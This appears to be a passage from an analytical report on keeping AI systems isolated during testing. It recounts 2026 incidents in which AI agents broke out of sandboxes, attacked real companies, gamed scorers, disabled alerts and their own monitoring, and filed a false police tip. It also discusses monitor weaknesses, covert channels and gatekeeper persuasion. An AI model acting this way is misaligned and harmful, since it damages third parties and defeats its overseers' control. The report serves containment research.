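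It is safer to give each test its own fixed copy of everything it needs, which staff prepare beforehand and delete afterwards. Disk space is cheap enough to do this for a set of packages. The strictest version is to use separate hardware for each test. A laboratory could afford that for ten careful runs of a small system, but not for tens of thousands. It could instead run those tests one after another on the same machine, with a secure reset between them.

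If a test is meant to show how agents cooperate, the barrier goes around the whole group, and the agents inside it can talk freely to one another.

### Leaks between disconnected machines

Researchers have shown that physically separate machines can leak small amounts of data, as TechTarget's *What is air gapping?* notes. This should matter little for most tests, because a leak needs a receiver, and a system below human level in a sealed room usually has no accomplice outside listening at the right time with the right equipment.

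At 100 bits per second, for example, a five-gigabyte model would take more than twelve years to leak, but a short password would take about a second, so the risk is greater for secrets than for the system itself. It becomes a practical problem if a spy has planted a receiver nearby, or if the receiver is another computer in the same room, such as one running a second test on the next bench. Keeping tests apart and banning phones and other wireless devices removes most of this risk without the expense of military-grade shielding.

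### What security specialists said in July 2026

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, and by the end of the month several specialists had called for air gaps. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said that such a model should be tested somewhere completely air-gapped from the internet. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, told Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, that air-gapping "kind of isn't optional anymore", because agents will look for a weakness in each layer in turn. In the same article, Andrew Scott of the security vendor Todyl said only that companies should "definitely" consider it. Chris Konrad of World Wide Technology offered his own company's test centre as a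 safe place for such work, which may well be true, but he has a commercial interest in saying so.

Others found different faults. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told IT Brew that OpenAI had perhaps been "a little sloppy" with its evaluations. To improve detection, he suggested using language models to read network logs continuously, because the logs contain too much for a person to follow. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois thought OpenAI had relied on a single assessment made at the start of the test. He wanted a new assessment, including of whether the task should continue, whenever a long-running system gained a new ability.

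In August some specialists argued for connecting test systems to the internet instead of isolating them. In TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026), Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that measuring what a model can do requires conditions as close as possible to the real threat. TNW points out that he has a stake in the debate, since Irregular's own misconfigurations had let models reach the internet. In Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), Federico Charosky of the security firm Quorum Cyber said it was too late to seal tests off, because models are already being tested on the internet, intentionally or not.

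In one of the two breaches, Anthropic's models went through a connection that was already open, so either a careful check of the settings or an air gap would have stopped them. In the other, OpenAI's models used a flaw that nobody knew about. Checking the settings wouldn't have revealed it, and monitoring could only have ended the breach sooner, but an air gap would have kept the models off the internet. Pilling and Sidhu therefore have the stronger case when the system being tested is good at finding software flaws, even if it is below human level in most other ways. Lahav's point is strongest for tests that need the live internet, which installing packages does not require.

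So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen partial isolation and do not require a full air gap. Anthropic's rules leave the connection to the model open and allow internet access for some evaluations case by case. OpenAI's plan restricts outbound connections and adds more barriers and alarms around them.

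## Breaches of isolation in 2026 and the move to offline training

OpenAI and Anthropic both intended the tests behind their July 2026 disclosures to run without internet access. Each company has since published a long account of its failures, so outsiders can see fairly well how isolated the tests were supposed to be, how isolated they actually were, and how long the breaches went unnoticed. By late October, Anthropic had restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations, and OpenAI had removed it from the training of its most capable models.

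### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The Hugging Face breach came out of a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI system has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, so it ran them without the full safeguards of its commercial products. An unreleased research model caused most of the damage. The test machines had no direct internet connection, only a link to the internal package server described in the last section.

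OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs two months earlier. On 12 May an agent left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet through the server. One team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the people in charge of security in July did not know about the message board the agents had built. On 4 July the agents' traffic took the server down. The security team closed the holes it knew about, rebuilt the server and let the tests resume, but by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

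They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Over the next few days they ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for its messaging platform. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, copied private test data into a public dataset. Fortune (2026) reports four other victims, all unnamed services. Agents also attacked OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the break-in, and staff connected it to the break-in the next day.

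The agents gained nothing from this. Most had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but some had read online that the scorer also checks how a system found the flag. OpenAI's version did not check this. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The case resembles the Super Mario example from 2016, except that these agents were also wrong about what would raise their score.

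OpenAI attributes the breach to several causes. Training had sometimes rewarded models for probing the systems around them. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning did not cover the test, and the usual safeguards were off. A later test found that the standard ChatGPT setup can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. The sandbox had passed OpenAI's own checks, but the package server contained flaws that nobody knew about.

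OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the alarm would have gone off about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitors, which made this test much easier than detecting a new escape.

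### Anthropic's search through old test runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. It began on 23 July, found signs of internet access the same day and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified the three incidents mentioned earlier, in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a fictional target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The exercises ran on the machines that Anthropic and Irregular had wrongly believed to be offline.

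Claude Opus 4.7 did the worst damage, in four runs of one exercise. The fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model attacked that company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July but reached only two, and neither had noticed anything.

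Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. It said that carefully checking the connections beforehand, or monitoring the logs live, could have revealed the problem sooner.

In September, Anthropic revised this account because its July search had missed some transcripts. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The earliest known breach had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other case as serious.

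Anthropic also retracted part of its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, on the grounds that Claude believed it was in a simulation. Its researchers then restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself had done so by luck, since it carried on in most of the reruns.

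Anthropic still believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had really been offline. That is surely right, but it also means nothing else would reliably have prevented them. A laboratory can't count on a system to notice that a barrier is missing and stay inside the environment.

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* includes Google among the companies with reports of misbehaving AI, but it is unclear what Google was testing or what isolation it thought was in place.

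### Tests with the live internet switched on

Some models did damage in tests that nobody had tried to isolate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, began a capture-the-flag exercise on 25 July. It gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits.

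The institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another laboratory. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August. Anthropic has acknowledged that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing.

Anthropic found more cases when it extended its review from cybersecurity to ordinary web tasks, and published them on 9 October. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that some of the cases involved the websites of US federal, state and local government agencies, and that Anthropic briefed the White House. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's scientific analysis tool, then found a flaw in the university's server and used it to finish the calculation there.

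The best documented case is a false tip about a murder. Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. It filled in the police department's form with an invented sighting of a suspect and submitted it. Its instructions had ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The department's system marked the message as spam, so it never reached the team that handles such tips. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic found it on 28 September. The police called that delay unacceptable.

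Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the ones from its cybersecurity tests, which seems fair given that it found little real harm. But they happened during everyday tasks, none of which required a model to attack anything.

### The training run of 20 September

OpenAI's second breach came after it had tightened its controls. A research model was being trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and adjusts to the scores it receives. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, not the live internet. OpenAI had blocked the obvious routes out, but the model used one misconfigured network setting to send questions to a public chatbot and read the answers.

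This time the alarm worked, reaching staff less than twelve minutes after the chatbot's first reply, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*. A reviewer picked it up three minutes later, but the model carried on for almost two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that since August, OpenAI had expected staff to pause a run if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false. Staff seem to have missed that deadline by a wide margin.

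The known harm was slight, since the model got answers from a chatbot and, as far as OpenAI has said, did not break into anyone's systems. OpenAI abandoned that model's training and paused training of its most capable systems for 11 days.

### Which breaches an air gap would have prevented

The table sorts the cases by the state of their isolation. Its last column assumes an air gap with the model inside it.

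| Case | State of the isolation | Time before anyone acted on it | Effect of a physical air gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's exercise | Never set up | Up to nine days before OpenAI heard | Would rule out the test in that form |
| Anthropic's web tasks | Never set up | Ten weeks for the police tip | Would protect real sites, but staff would have to supply copies |
| Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents | Set up wrongly, with the connection open | Up to about seven months | Would have prevented all four |
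| OpenAI's training run of 20 September | Set up wrongly, with one bad setting | Minutes to the alarm, over two hours to the stop | Would have prevented it |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | In place and defeated | Eight days from the break-in to the alarm | Would have protected outside companies, but probably not OpenAI's own cluster |

Where nobody set up isolation, a stronger barrier would not have helped, because the testers wanted the system to reach the outside. A sealed laboratory needs a rule for when a test may do that. The UK institute had a reason to go online, but it is harder to see why a model practising on web forms needed the police department's real one. In another of Anthropic's cases, the testers had made a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form. Without a live connection,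 the attempt would have produced an error message.

Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents are the best argument for physically disconnecting test machines from outside networks, because a machine with no network connection stays isolated even if the laboratory and its evaluator misunderstand each other. A laboratory that sends its systems to an outside evaluator needs to inspect the evaluator's machines as carefully as its own.

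The September breach was partly a wrong setting and partly a defeated barrier. Anthropic's models found an open connection, whereas OpenAI's model had to get around several closed ones to find the setting that was wrong. A quick check, such as trying to open a search engine from the test machine, would probably have found nothing, so whoever checks this kind of isolation has to try as hard to get out as the system will.

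Only the Hugging Face breach involved isolation that was set up as intended and then failed. To guard against this, a laboratory has to reduce the number of services that connect its isolated systems to the outside and prepare for one of them to fail. Staff also need the authority to act on odd behavior when they first see it. OpenAI had about six weeks between first seeing such behavior in late May and the break-in, and an ordinary employee who could halt the runs might have helped more than another layer of software.

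### Training on a stored copy of the web

After the July breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let the work resume case by case. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Anthropic also paused some training and moved staff to security work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work.

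The September breach led to the 11-day pause. On 29 September, before training resumed, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. They recommend that developers test the sandbox, and every service the model could reach from it, by having recent versions of that model attack them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these services include the stored copy of the web. The guidelines also call for records that nobody can alter later, much like the second version of Yudkowsky's flight recorder.

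Training restarted on 1 October. On 23 October OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access until its safeguards improve enough to justify more access. It has built what it calls an "offline world" of saved and indexed web pages. Agents can search and browse these pages and use applications, with the same kinds of tools as before, but nothing they do reaches a real website. They can communicate only with agents they are authorised to contact. Engadget reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluation, and that it did not describe the improvements that would end the restriction.

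The offline world was already in use on 20 September. According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the September model found a way out of it. The policy had therefore already failed once when OpenAI announced it. A stored copy of the web removes a model's ordinary reasons to go online but doesn't close the routes by which it could.

To look for those routes, OpenAI set teams of its own agents to break out, which is known as red-teaming. The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They found previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape from virtual machines, and a way for agents on supposedly separate machines to exchange messages through the hardware. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in its source code in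 February without knowing that it was a security problem, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), but they had not released a new version. Any laboratory that runs ordinary software in its isolated systems is exposed to flaws of this kind.

OpenAI said in summary that its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. The clusters still had some outside connections for recording performance, keeping logs and checking identities. The agents found flaws in almost every one of these services that gave them "limited forms of internet access", according to OpenAI's post, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI's confidence therefore depended partly on its monitors seeing anyone who used them. OpenAI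 has since patched the flaws and tightened the network rules.

Those monitors also have weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that assess AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review had found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its product safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. In early October, during ordinary programming work at OpenAI, one agent switched off alerts to the security team and another removed its own monitoring software. According to Clubic, OpenAI said the agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the safeguards. One of Anthropic's new monitors, tested on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, missed the incident because it judged from the model's written reasoning that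 the environment was simulated.

On 18 November OpenAI set out its wider approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which concludes from the Hugging Face breach that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. During training, OpenAI now uses sandboxes inside virtual machines and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage. A central control stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI built it into the systems that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team having its own switch.

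That control would have shortened the September delay only a little if most of the two and a half hours passed before anyone gave the order. A laboratory testing a small system could fairly easily have the alarm stop the run without an order, because a false alarm would lose only that run.

OpenAI isolates models mainly during research. Once employees start using a model for practical work, it can have broader access to the internet, the company's messages and its code, and OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on live monitoring. The October announcement therefore covers the stage when OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave, but does not promise that its strongest models will stay offline.

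Anthropic's restriction of 9 October instead covers live internet access across internal evaluations. Anthropic says it will last until the company can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic has moved some public tests offline and dropped others. It has also added tools that detect and block unsafe actions on the web, and The Tribune reports that in tests they stopped every incident Anthropic had described. Like OpenAI's replay, these tests checked for problems the company already knew about.

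### The cost of running offline

Steven Adler, a former researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in practice mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also doubted that the gain in safety would justify the burden for a company that did it alone.

The first objection is a good argument against a full air gap around a large data centre. OpenAI avoided the problem by isolating its models while still letting its researchers run experiments remotely. But a cluster that staff can use remotely still has outside connections, and the red-teaming agents found flaws in almost all of the remaining ones. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible at present because some monitoring and testing needs outside links.

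Adler's objection is much weaker for a sealed laboratory that tests one small system, because a few people can walk to a locked room and the system may need only one machine.

In September, an anonymous security engineer at OpenAI explained why it is hard for the company to simply unplug its models, as five to ten people suggested almost every time he wrote about sandboxes. He said that training uses many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Each change can open a new connection. This seems to be the main reason isolation is harder for a large developer than for the laboratory in the earlier proposals, where a small team runs a fixed test.

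OpenAI has repeatedly mentioned the cost but has not given a dollar figure. The August and September pauses lasted about 25 days in total, though they covered different work. In August, a significant number of research tasks were still waiting for OpenAI to upgrade their environments, and the company reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the models it covers. OpenAI has also reserved a substantial amount of computing for continuous red-teaming, which a developer has to keep paying for as its models improve.

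Adler's second objection, about acting alone, was stronger before October. Anthropic imposed its restrictions two weeks before OpenAI announced its own, so two of the leading developers are now held back to some degree. OpenAI still thinks it is at a disadvantage. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes an essay from the end of November in which OpenAI said that its September pause had hurt its competitive position and that it often didn't know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. OpenAI wants shared standards so that more cautious developers don't fall behind.

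The pauses and engineering work slowed OpenAI down. But if OpenAI is right that training doesn't need the live internet, a competitor that stays connected gains little, mostly the money it saves by not building and defending an offline copy. It also risks having to explain to another company or a police department what its model did. By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

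## Limiting contact between the system and people

Somebody has to read the results of a test, so an AI system can affect the outside world even without a network connection. Its output can influence whether that person plugs in a cable, runs a program or carries a file to another computer.

Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes three ways contact with people could go wrong for an AI that only answers questions. The AI could persuade people to release it, give them something with a hidden danger, or become so useful that they can't do without it. He had superintelligence in mind, but all three can happen with weaker systems.

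### Persuasion, hidden harm and dependence

A persuaded gatekeeper lets the system out knowingly, believing it is right. Armstrong imagines a system that offers a world free of poverty and disease, or whatever the gatekeeper most wants. A system below human level would probably do better with a mundane technical excuse, such as claiming that the test will only work if someone installs an update from the internet.

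People who would never agree to release a system can still help it cause harm if the danger is hidden from them. Armstrong's example is a brilliant piece of technology with an undetectable "poison pill" inside. Babcock and colleagues add that releasing a system can look harmless, especially to someone who doesn't know what plugging in a device will do. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package worked in a similar way, since it ran on real systems without the model persuading anyone. Even if the system has no plan, a careless programmer can cause much the same result by running its faulty code outside the laboratory.

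People become dependent on a system when they rely on it so heavily that they dare not switch it off. Armstrong was thinking of whole economies, but a laboratory could become dependent on a smaller scale if the system under test also wrote the laboratory's tools and read its logs. Anthropic has already used Claude to review test runs of its own models. A small laboratory can avoid the problem by never giving the system under test any work the laboratory needs.

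### Restricting the answers

Text-only output is the mildest restriction. It rules out images, sound and moving parts. Babcock and colleagues think a system could hide messages in images. The restriction barely limits tests of a system that works in text, but it would make tests of an image generator or a robot controller almost pointless. It doesn't block persuasive arguments or harmful code, since both are text.

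Limiting the system to short answers is a stricter measure. Armstrong suggests allowing only "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which would make manipulation much slower. Each answer carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, whereas a probability given to three figures carries about 10. He notes that allowing probabilities is riskier but may require fewer follow-up questions. Babcock and colleagues describe a stricter version, with a small number of yes-or-no answers that are securely shuffled before anyone sees them, presumably so that the system can't arrange them into a message. Twenty of these answers hold at most 20 bits, less than three letters take up in an ordinary text file, which is too little for much of an argument.

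Even a one-bit answer can do harm if it is false. For example, a system that wrongly says "yes" when asked whether a chemical is safe to handle could cause an injury. Armstrong makes the broader point that limiting the size of a system's answers doesn't stop it from using their content to steer people.

Babcock and colleagues class shuffled yes-or-no answers as heavy containment, at the opposite end of their scale from filters and sandboxes. Staff who receive only these answers can't read the system's code, follow its reasoning or notice behavior they hadn't thought to ask about. The restriction would matter less for many tests of prehuman systems, because those tests end in a pass or a fail anyway. A grading program inside the sandbox can run the system's code and report only whether it worked. The complete output can stay on the recorder until someone needs it to explain a strange result.

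Capping the number of questions limits the system's opportunities to manipulate people. The cap only works if it applies to the total across all staff and sessions, since otherwise ten people with ten questions each would give the system a hundred opportunities. The drawback is that staff must plan their questions beforehand and can't follow up on an ambiguous answer once they run out.

Armstrong also proposes random checks, because none of these limits shows whether an answer is true. Staff ask only questions they could solve themselves, given enough time. After the system has answered them all, staff choose some answers at random and check them thoroughly. They have to choose afterwards because a system that could tell which questions were tests might answer those differently. If a thousand random answers all prove correct, staff can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.3%. But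 if one of 10,000 answers contains a planted flaw, a check of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing it.

This checking takes a lot of work, and it rules out the questions that people most need help with. Armstrong was writing about superintelligence, but the checking suits a system below human level better, because people can solve most of the problems that such a system can solve.

### Restricting who talks to the system and what it learns

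Using several gatekeepers can make a laboratory safer or less safe, depending on whether each can open the exit alone or all must agree. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of persuading any one person, independently of the others. With three gatekeepers, the chance of release is about 27% if any of them can open the exit alone and 0.1% if all three must agree. In practice, the second figure would be higher, because colleagues tend to find the same arguments convincing, and Armstrong expects an advanced system to exploit rivalries between them. It would help if one of the three never talked to the system and only read the transcript later.

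Every extra gatekeeper takes staff time and slows decisions. As a related measure, Babcock and colleagues suggest that outside supervisors watch in real time and that the laboratory test these supervisors with varied drills. They class this as medium containment, which responsible researchers would probably accept because it keeps costs within the same order of magnitude.

They also want to keep the system from learning about the people around it, especially from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Their list of sensitive material also includes books on psychology, negotiation and salesmanship, and manuals for the hardware and software the system runs on. Hiding things from a contained AI is easier than hiding them from a hacker because the researchers control everything it learns from. This was truer in 2017 than it is for a model trained on a large part of the web,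 because that training data already includes books on salesmanship. A laboratory can still withhold its employees' names, work histories and messages without affecting most tests.

Leaving out more than that hinders safety research, since one of its aims is to build systems that learn what people value. Babcock and colleagues point out that a system would also need information about people's preferences to manipulate them.

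The last restriction separates the people who talk to the system from those who can release it, so that persuading the person at the terminal is not enough to get it out. Few people need to talk to the system, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully. Screening also matters because an employee might release a system on purpose for ideological reasons, as Babcock and colleagues warn. However, whoever can release the system usually relies on a report from whoever talked to it, and may hear the system's argument second-hand from a trusted colleague. It would be safer to write down the conditions for release before the test and have the person who can release the system check only those. This makes the laboratory slower, and it will sometimes turn down a reasonable request that nobody foresaw.

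### The AI-box role-plays

The best-known evidence about gatekeepers comes from a role-playing game that Yudkowsky proposed in 2002. He was arguing with people who thought a sealed computer with one text channel could hold any AI, because the person at the other end could always say no. He offered to play the AI in a private online chat of at least two hours, and to pay the gatekeeper $10 if he failed to persuade them to let him out. Nathan Russell accepted in March, David McFadzean played for $20 in July, and both let him out.

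The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules afterwards:

- The AI player can't offer or threaten anything in the real world.
- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so a trick doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking for the whole time, but may resist by any means, including flat refusal.
- There is one gatekeeper, who has sole power to release the AI and can't consult friends.
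- The AI player decides the results of any test the gatekeeper runs within the story.
- Neither player reveals anything but the outcome, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that nobody could read the winning argument and decide that it wouldn't have worked on them. He later played three more games against people who offered much larger stakes, sometimes thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped, which left him with three wins in five.

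Other people have played since, with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported a win in each role in 2013, and by the end of that year had three wins and three losses. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is another gatekeeper's account of losing. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

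These games are weak evidence that a real gatekeeper would give in. The gatekeepers knew that no AI would escape and that they stood to lose very little. The gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's third win later wrote that he hadn't cared about the stakes, and he still supports containing AI. The rules also forbid a gatekeeper's most sensible defences. One commenter on the frustrated player's account said he would tell a real AI that he wanted to think overnight and ask other people, which the game doesn't allow.

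The experiments are equally weak evidence that a gatekeeper would hold out. A human played the AI and had only a couple of hours. The rules excluded tricks, which a real system could use to escape. The AI player also didn't win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a dangerous machine. A determined gatekeeper can refuse for two hours, but refusing is much harder for somebody who works with the system every day and needs its answers.

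The win count is also weak evidence. Yudkowsky won three of five games, which would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95% even if the games were a random sample. They weren't, because at first he played only people who both advocated containment and said they couldn't imagine giving in. Without the transcripts, nobody else can judge whether his arguments would work on a trained employee. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He also suggested versions with a committee of gatekeepers, or in which a trick would count as a win. A laboratory could learn more from either version than from the original game.

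### AI against expert human persuaders

There is now far better evidence on persuasion itself. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

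The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. Most could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the shift in agreement compared with the control group.

| Persuaders | Number | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
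| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, no individual persuader clearly did better than the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group.

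Another experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

The speed and length of its replies seem to explain most of the AI's lead. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a persuader was making things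 up.

This supports only strict limits on output. An AI limited to 50 words at a time was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, so a short paragraph is not a safe format, unlike a yes or no answer. A laboratory could also delay the replies, with little downside except lost time. Withholding personal information might help less than Babcock and colleagues hoped, because the models in the policy experiments were instructed to use information about the issue in their arguments.

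These participants were paid volunteers with nothing to lose by changing their minds about a policy, whereas a trained gatekeeper knows that the other party is an AI, knows what it might try to achieve, and has instructions to refuse its requests. That knowledge may protect the gatekeeper less than it seems, because earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive. The Hackenburg study didn't train its participants to resist persuasion, so its results don't show how much training would help. Its conversations were also short, with a median of 14 minutes, while a gatekeeper might talk to a system for weeks.

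When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. There was no detectable effect on a new donation. But a gatekeeper only has to be wrong once, so this fading helps only if there is a delay between the conversation and the decision. The study didn't measure opinions the next day or the next week, so it is unclear how long that delay should be.

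A system below human level overall can therefore still be very persuasive. The models in the study included ChatGPT-4o, which few people would have called human-level overall, and the AI's main advantage was that it could produce many relevant claims quickly. That takes broad knowledge and fast writing, but not a long-term plan or a deep understanding of the reader. A small system trained only on video games has much less knowledge and writing ability, so its testers can probably talk to it fairly freely. It would be wise to test a general language model's persuasiveness on volunteers who have no access to the laboratory before any employee has long conversations with the model.

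## Erasing, resetting or destroying the hardware

After a test, the computer may still hold something the system wrote, and the next system to run there may find it. To prevent this, a laboratory can wipe or destroy its equipment after every run. It can also stop or destroy a machine during a run if an alarm goes off, which guards against a different threat, namely what the system might do while it is still running.

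Wiping removes what an AI system has left on the hardware after a test. It is enough only if the run has ended, nothing has escaped, and the staff's tools can reach every place where the system could have written data.

Destroying the equipment after a run makes sense when staff don't trust their tools to find everything left on it, or fear that somebody will take apart a discarded disk. It doesn't undo anything the system did while it was running.

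When a machine has to be stopped during a run, speed matters more than thoroughness because the system is still acting. Pulling the plug takes a second, but overwriting a large disk can take hours. An emergency stop also depends on somebody noticing the breach in time. In the Hugging Face breach, the alarm came eight days late, and by then even destroying the test machines would not have prevented anything.

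### Where a run leaves traces

Besides a secure reset, Babcock and colleagues wanted to stop a system from reading deleted files in a disk's free space or storing anything that lasts into the next test. They were stricter about firmware, the built-in software of a component, and held that the system should never be able to rewrite it.

The table shows where traces can survive and how to remove them. Accelerators are the chips that do most of an AI model's arithmetic.

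| Place | What may remain | What clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, including the accelerators' own | Parts of the model and its recent work | Cutting the power, during or after a run |
| Disks and flash drives | Files, deleted files and data in hidden spare space | Wiping the whole drive, or destroying it |
| Device firmware | Altered built-in software | Rewriting it from a trusted copy, or destroying the component |
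| Network equipment | Settings, stored traffic and altered firmware | A factory reset with fresh firmware, or destroying it |
| Logs | Everything the system wrote | Erasing every copy, though staff will usually want to keep them |
| Backups | Copies of any of these files | Erasing or destroying each backup; wrecking the test machine leaves them intact |

Working memory is the easiest to clear, but staff should disconnect the power, because a quick restart may leave some data behind.

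Firmware is the hardest part to reset. A component's existing firmware often installs its own updates, so altered firmware could report a successful update and change nothing. A careful laboratory would write to the chip directly with separate equipment, but this is slow, and impossible on some components. It is much easier to deny the system access to firmware from the start, as the 2016 paper recommends.

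Laboratories should protect logs rather than erase them. Logs can still carry a message from one system to another if a model reads them, as Claude does at Anthropic, so later test systems shouldn't have access to them.

Staff can easily forget about backups when they erase a disk. If an automatic backup copies a test disk at midnight and staff wipe the disk in the morning, restoring from that backup may bring back the files they meant to erase. Test machines should be kept out of the ordinary backup system.

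### The three grades of sanitisation

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), or SP 800-88, is the US government's guide to erasing storage. It defines three grades of sanitization, which differ in how hard it would be to recover the data. The version cited here is the July draft of the current revision. The final version, which NIST issued in September 2025, leaves most technical details to other standards.

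- Clear removes data from every location that a user can ordinarily reach, usually by overwriting it. It defeats simple recovery through the normal connection.
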